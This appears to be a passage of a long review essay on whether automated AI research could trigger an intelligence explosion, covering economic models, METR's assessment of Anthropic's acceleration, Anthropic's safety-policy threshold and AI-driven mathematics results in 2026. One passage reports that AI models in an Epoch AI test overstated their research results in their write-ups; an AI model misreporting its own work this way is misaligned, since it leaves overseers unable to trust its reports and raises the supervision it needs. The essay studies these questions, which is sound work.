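AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to test their ideas. If they can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking carefully, for instance by designing smaller tests that are just as informative, a fixed supply of chips need not stop AI research from speeding itself up. If every promising idea needs its own large test, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run their tests.

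Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, scarce compute limits what extra labour can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper in that period while researchers' wages rose, so the way the companies changed their mix of chips and staff gives some evidence of how well one can replace the other. When they measured computing power directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute.

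Whitfill and Wu also tried counting experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models were growing so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves.

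Both results come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, the ratio in a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments took 90 per cent of the compute for research and development and final training runs took 10 per cent. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong.

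Which of the two results holds depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Developers already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will behave, and AI researchers might get better at this. Yet some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let developers train a more powerful model on the same chips. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly that powerful, they can run no more tests than before.

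The limit on the speedup could still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the standard formula with a σ of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster, so ten years of progress at the old pace would take four months. With a σ close to zero there would be almost no gain, so the uncertainty about experiments matters at least as much as the uncertainty about r.

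Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. AI can generate its own training data where a program can check the answers. This suits AI research, where an agent can test a change and see whether it helped, much better than it suits biology.

### Tasks that stay with people

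Jones's equation with L = C · A assumes that AI already does all the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a more gradual change across a whole economy, in which discoveries in one sector help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Chan and colleagues base on this work their conclusion that hard tasks need not stop an acceleration if automation is fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

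Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is fast enough, and first objects to treating research effort as one number. If research effort were one number, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute produces.

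Efficiency and capability each have their own return to research, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs both returns to be above 1. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly and the project then waits for people to do the rest. If capability improves but efficiency does not, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks with the same total amount of AI labour.

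Tadepalli estimates how much research improves AI's efficiency by dividing the rate at which AI has been getting cheaper at a fixed level of performance by the growth rate of research staff. The result, 1.07, means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain the loop requires.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The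 estimated return is 3.45, which means that when research doubles, the ceiling that human tasks place on progress rises about elevenfold.

Both figures are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values from the published ranges:

| Which returns are above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
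| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurs, not the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the existing evidence, much of which is noisy or from different periods. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth had one. Better data on how quickly AI is becoming more efficient to run would settle more of the question than better data on everything else in the model.

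The figure for capability deserves more suspicion than its size suggests, because it rests on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard, so that AI able to do a week's work can also do everything shorter. Deciding which line of research to abandon may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also leaves out experiments that need their own chips, which would make an explosion less likely, and the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which would make one more likely.

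### The time one round takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with the 17-month projection of Chan and colleagues. In their projection, the third doubling of efficiency takes about two and a half months, less time than one training run, and the ninth takes about 16 days. To keep to that schedule, a company would have to get several doublings out of each training run, or find most of its improvements without training a new model from scratch.

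Developers can speed up AI research by continuing to improve one model with further rounds of training, and by using more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, and suggests that both could keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has direct evidence of how far this can go.

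Intelligence cannot remove the delay altogether. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates a search for improvements in which every test takes a fixed time and greater intelligence only helps an agent choose better tests. An agent that always picks the most productive idea can be at most ten times faster than one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When each test took 100 times as long, even the agent with perfect judgement needed about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk focuses mainly on physical experiments and accepts that digital ones allow much faster trial and error. The simulated agent also tests its ideas one after another, whereas an AI company can run many tests at once if it has the chips. But a company that needs the result of one long training run before it can plan the next faces the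 same limit.

Ord derives a general result from this delay. Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement sped up research the moment it appeared. In reality, each improvement must first go through the loop, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. When progress comes in steps, it reaches infinity at a finite date, a singularity, if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gains grow without limit.

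The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, when computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI running on those computers did all the research needed to improve them, the first doubling would take two years. The faster machines would then do the same amount of research in half the time, so the second doubling would take one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. In Ord's version, adding the same fixed amount each round would be enough to reach infinity, as long as the rounds kept getting shorter in this way.

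Now suppose that every round takes six months and squares the efficiency of the software. Over two years, efficiency goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Six months later, it exceeds four billion. This growth eventually outgrows any exponential curve, but efficiency never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fits into any period. The same is true if the rounds get shorter, as long as their total length still grows without limit. Ord concludes that we should expect a strong feedback loop to produce this kind of growth, which is faster than any exponential but has no singularity.

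The time each round of improvement takes probably cannot shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened each round, and then settle into much faster exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off near some limit on what software or hardware can do.

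This also limits what anyone could learn by watching AI progress. If AI's abilities grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued for ever, it would never produce a singularity, though many readers of the economic models would conclude that one was on its way. For the same reason, an r above 1 over a few years is evidence of acceleration but cannot show how it would end. Acceleration could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord thinks that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring much of the danger.

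### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop could already sustain itself, with AI progress continuing to accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stopped growing. They trace an improvement through the loop and multiply the strengths of the links. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round.

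The first link in the loop runs from research effort to efficiency. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the link's strength at 1, meaning that doubling effort doubles efficiency. The second runs from efficiency to ability, which they measure with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about four and a half points. The last link, from ability back to research effort, is the least certain. For the loop to sustain itself, those points would have to double research effort, so each would have to raise it by about 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

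On this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger. But the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop has already passed. It is just as possible that the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute given to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher.

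Passing the threshold could also be temporary. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and least with new designs that need long tests. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the total would only halve. Similarly, code that already runs at half of a chip's potential speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the part that is holding it back.

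If a feedback loop in AI research stalls, money can restart it, because better AI brings in revenue that can buy more chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives software improvements alone about even odds of sustaining an acceleration, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. The paper gives higher odds to the slower feedback loops in which AI improves chip design and production.

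Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI might become far better than people at optimising software, and at other work that a computer can check, while a lack of suitable training data held it back elsewhere. AI research would then accelerate sharply with much less effect on economic growth, at least until the new methods began to help with work that is harder to check.

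## What has been measured inside the AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the strength of the loop from public benchmarks and engineers' reports of their own productivity. Benchmarks test how well a finished model performs, so they cannot measure how much it helps its makers build the next one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed this out when it published internal figures in *When AI builds itself*. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have released more data about their own research, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine its records.

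### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, the evaluator that publishes the time horizons Tadepalli used, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, took no payment and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team also studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models, and had not asked to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

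Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It could date models that Anthropic never released by when most employees got access to them. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

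That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the size of a ten-point gain depends on assumptions about how hard the tests are. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

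The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That would resemble the one-time saving from the photocopier. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible. People who watch only public releases may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it has begun.

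Readers cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

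Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. The redactions are most frustrating here, because the finding bears directly on the frictions that could stop the loop, and outsiders have to take it largely on trust. METR also disclosed that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions, and that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

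### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors besides AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra pace, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

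In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains how a twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company can both be true.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, and the supply of chips is growing no faster than before, this takes nine times as much labour. Diminishing returns raise the requirement further. Cotra estimates that each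 researcher would need a speed-up of very roughly ten times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weak confirmation. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's controlled trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 per cent. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

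Cotra's figure also implies that AI's contribution grew extremely quickly within a few months. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) put the speed-up in labour at about 1.55 times, though with low confidence. In Cotra's simple model, that would make methods improve only about 1.25 times as fast. If both estimates are roughly right, AI explains little of the acceleration in its first six months and most of it since, which fits METR's view that other causes were important at first.

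Cotra takes this possibility seriously. Better models would speed up researchers further, and simply extrapolating this compounding gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion. But the published scores do not show that the pace is still increasing. They fit a single change from a slower steady rate to a faster one, and at a steady twice the old rate, a decade's progress would take five years. Whether the rate keeps rising depends on r and on the supply of chips for experiments.

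### Why more code need not mean as much more progress

In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This figure doesn't measure how much sooner the work was finished, since engineers still had to decide what they wanted and review the results. Anthropic also reported a figure more relevant to speed: each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

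An earlier figure of the same kind showed that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become, given that writing code is only part of their job.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four hours choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every experiment takes the same proportion of each. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher could use the four hours saved to run twice as many experiments, which would need twice as much code. A researcher who produces eight times as much code must either be getting some value from code that was previously not worth writing, or be producing a lot of code that nobody needs.

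Kwa begins with the first possibility. In a standard economic formula, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of each kind of work if the two started with equal shares of the researcher's time. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work therefore gives about 2.8 (√8) times as much research per person. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for the other work.

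Research also needs compute, so it speeds up less than the researchers' labour does. Kwa estimates the overall effect with a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, raising the labour speed-up to the power of 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain for researchers then makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The next step is to adjust for code that is longer than necessary. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, although the true figure could have been anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

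| What the extra code is worth | Useful code | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| As above, and half of the remaining code is worthless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

The last row is an illustration, but worthless code is a real concern. Kwa observed that people at METR now generate many things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled researchers' speed, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate, though some colleagues disagreed. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis, and including it would raise the result.

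Under the same formula, the newer 45-fold figure would mean that researchers work 6.7 times as fast and research advances 2.8 times as fast. That is near the top of METR's range. The two code figures have different baselines, and the formula becomes less trustworthy as code takes less effort to produce, because people have less reason to ask whether a piece of it is worth having.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a measure with a similar weakness. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this counts the time agents spend running, in units of eight hours, regardless of what they achieve. If a researcher sets three agents to work on the same fault overnight and two get nowhere, all three still count. The figure is good evidence that researchers now delegate a great deal.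 In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This share is closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion than a count of lines of code or hours, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any systematic error in their ratings would bias the estimate.

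The 26 per cent figure is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If it were a share of working time, and that work became instantaneous while everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. In practice, AI also helps with much of the other 74 per cent. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the work people still lead will be about as easy to hand over to AI as the work they have already handed over.

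### What happens when AI works alone

Tests of whether AI can do original research by itself have produced much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

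Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from human researchers who had not yet published on them. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers then judged the results and rejected both.

One test covered a single invention and the other covered two projects, so neither can give a reliable success rate. Both also used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Epoch AI tried two newer models as well, which did better without fully solving the problem, but they already had knowledge of the human method. This is a difficulty for any test of originality, because later models may learn a published answer in training, and the test then measures how well they can use a known idea.

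OpenAI's figures for routine research tasks are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

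All of this is consistent with METR's estimate, which measured how fast a company of people and AI systems together improves its models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life". One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. If an agent can implement an idea in an hour, those experiments become worth trying, even if people still have to supply all the good ideas.

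The failures matter more for what comes next because people still have to supervise the agents, and a model that exaggerates its findings needs more supervision. If AI became reliable at choosing and judging research, the same amount of hardware could produce a greater acceleration than METR found.

### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic uses a measure of this acceleration to decide when its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, should treat AI research as more dangerous. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research caused the speedup, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

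A threshold of this kind does not require anyone to predict when AI will reach a particular level. The company has to respond when progress doubles, whether that happens next month or in ten years. The threshold can also take effect well before AI does all the research. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that substantial acceleration could contribute to the danger before automation was complete.

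The rate of progress is hard to measure, though, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values well below and well above the threshold. The choice of baseline also affects the result. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained period before AI made much difference, while METR compared recent progress with a nineteen-month period that included a slow stretch. Using a faster period would lower the estimate. But if AI was already helping during those nineteen months, progress without it would have been slower, and the true ratio would be higher. It also matters how much of the increase is due to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.8.

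Anthropic's estimates of AI's effect on research moved closer to the threshold over the year. In April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It judged this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

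In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thought the company had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. A company that acts on a forecast does not have to wait for a year of clear measurements, during which it could build the models it was worried about, but it has to trust its own judgement about models that do not yet exist.

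## Mathematics and cryptography in 2026, where no experiments are needed

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the first fields outside AI research in which anyone can watch discovery speed up, and most of the change came within a few months of 2026. Mathematical results are public, and a computer can check many of the proofs, whereas readers of METR's assessment have to take much of the evidence about Anthropic on trust.

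The year before had given little sign of it. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing answers on the internet, as Olson (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. In July 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI published the solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, Fortune (2026) still reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thought AI could not write a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, and language models tended to fill gaps with plausible filler.

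### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. The equations treat air or water as continuous, with no molecules. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time. That would be a singularity like the one in von Foerster's population curve. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer.

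According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others looked for a singularity. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed each group's most useful ideas to the rest. A group of about 10,000 agents found a singularity on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another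 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread. The fluid's speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous, and the agents had to make them cancel precisely enough that the outside force stayed smooth.

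The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they stack infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination contains a singularity. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but in their own version the combined force was no longer smooth. The agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The 88 hours therefore cover only the final stage of work that Martínez-Zoroa had begun by 2021 in a doctoral dissertation.

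In the final stage, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text, across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million at the same price. This agrees with an OpenAI researcher's estimate of several million dollars. The cost is more than the prize money, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

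The rumours that started the effort concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. They had used models from several companies, including OpenAI's. In a statement, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to this work. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, but says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

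Buckmaster also said publicly that he was warned, "Why would you ruin your career?", at a meeting with OpenAI employees on 6 September. Live Science centred its report on that remark. Whatever happened at that meeting, mathematicians now have a practical problem because the company that supplies their research assistant may be working on the same theorem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether they can trust such tools with unpublished ideas.

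OpenAI's result left open what happens to a fluid that nothing pushes from outside. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it, too, can form a singularity, which Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

### 722 manuscripts in a day

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported on 21 September that the model that solved Navier–Stokes had also resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

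This time, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent rather than from a swarm, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average leaves out the failures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* notes, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the total comes to about 32 hours of such computing per result, whereas a doctoral student may spend years on one problem.

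The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that readers caught within a day. An undetected error could similarly spread through any group of papers that build on one another.

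Some of the 372 problems may have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Scientific American that a reputation for being hard can put people off trying a problem, so an easy solution goes unnoticed. He expected language models to find many more such solutions. Neglect could plausibly explain a success that takes one agent and one prompt, but it cannot explain Navier–Stokes, which had a million-dollar prize and decades of attention from experts.

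### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, AI removed an assumption that other researchers had been building on since 1999. In the problem computer scientists call 3-SAT, there is a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can take this form.

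With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoided trying them all, but each extra switch still multiplied the worst-case running time of every known method by some fixed factor above 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method can bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1.

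On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for which the average factor per switch falls towards 1 as the number of switches grows, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. This algorithm also counts how many settings satisfy the rules. Both refutations have machine-checked proofs.

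The hypothesis mattered because researchers used it to show that other problems are hard. If they could not prove directly that a scheduling problem needs exponential time, they could prove that any much faster method for it would also give a much faster method for 3-SAT, which the hypothesis ruled out. Such proofs still correctly link the two problems, but they no longer show that either is hard. The same is true of results that relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is also false. The scheduling problem may still be hard, but researchers have lost their reason for thinking so. The question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether problems of this sort have truly fast solutions, remains open.

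The result has no practical effect for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate how large a problem must be before the new algorithm beats trying every possibility. The better of its two versions needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold such a problem in memory. A discovery can overturn decades of theory without changing technology, which is a reason not to judge the pace of invention by the pace of new theorems.

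Other similarly famous results came that autumn. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after about six weeks' work. A month earlier Tao had guessed that people and AI together would prove it around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's 2009 conjecture about quantum computing.

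### Why these fields went first

A mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permits. Almost none of the work has to wait for a physical process, so AI can speed up nearly all of it, which by Amdahl's rule allows a large overall speedup. OpenAI could also have some agents try to prove a statement while others tried to disprove it, and a failed attempt used only computing time.

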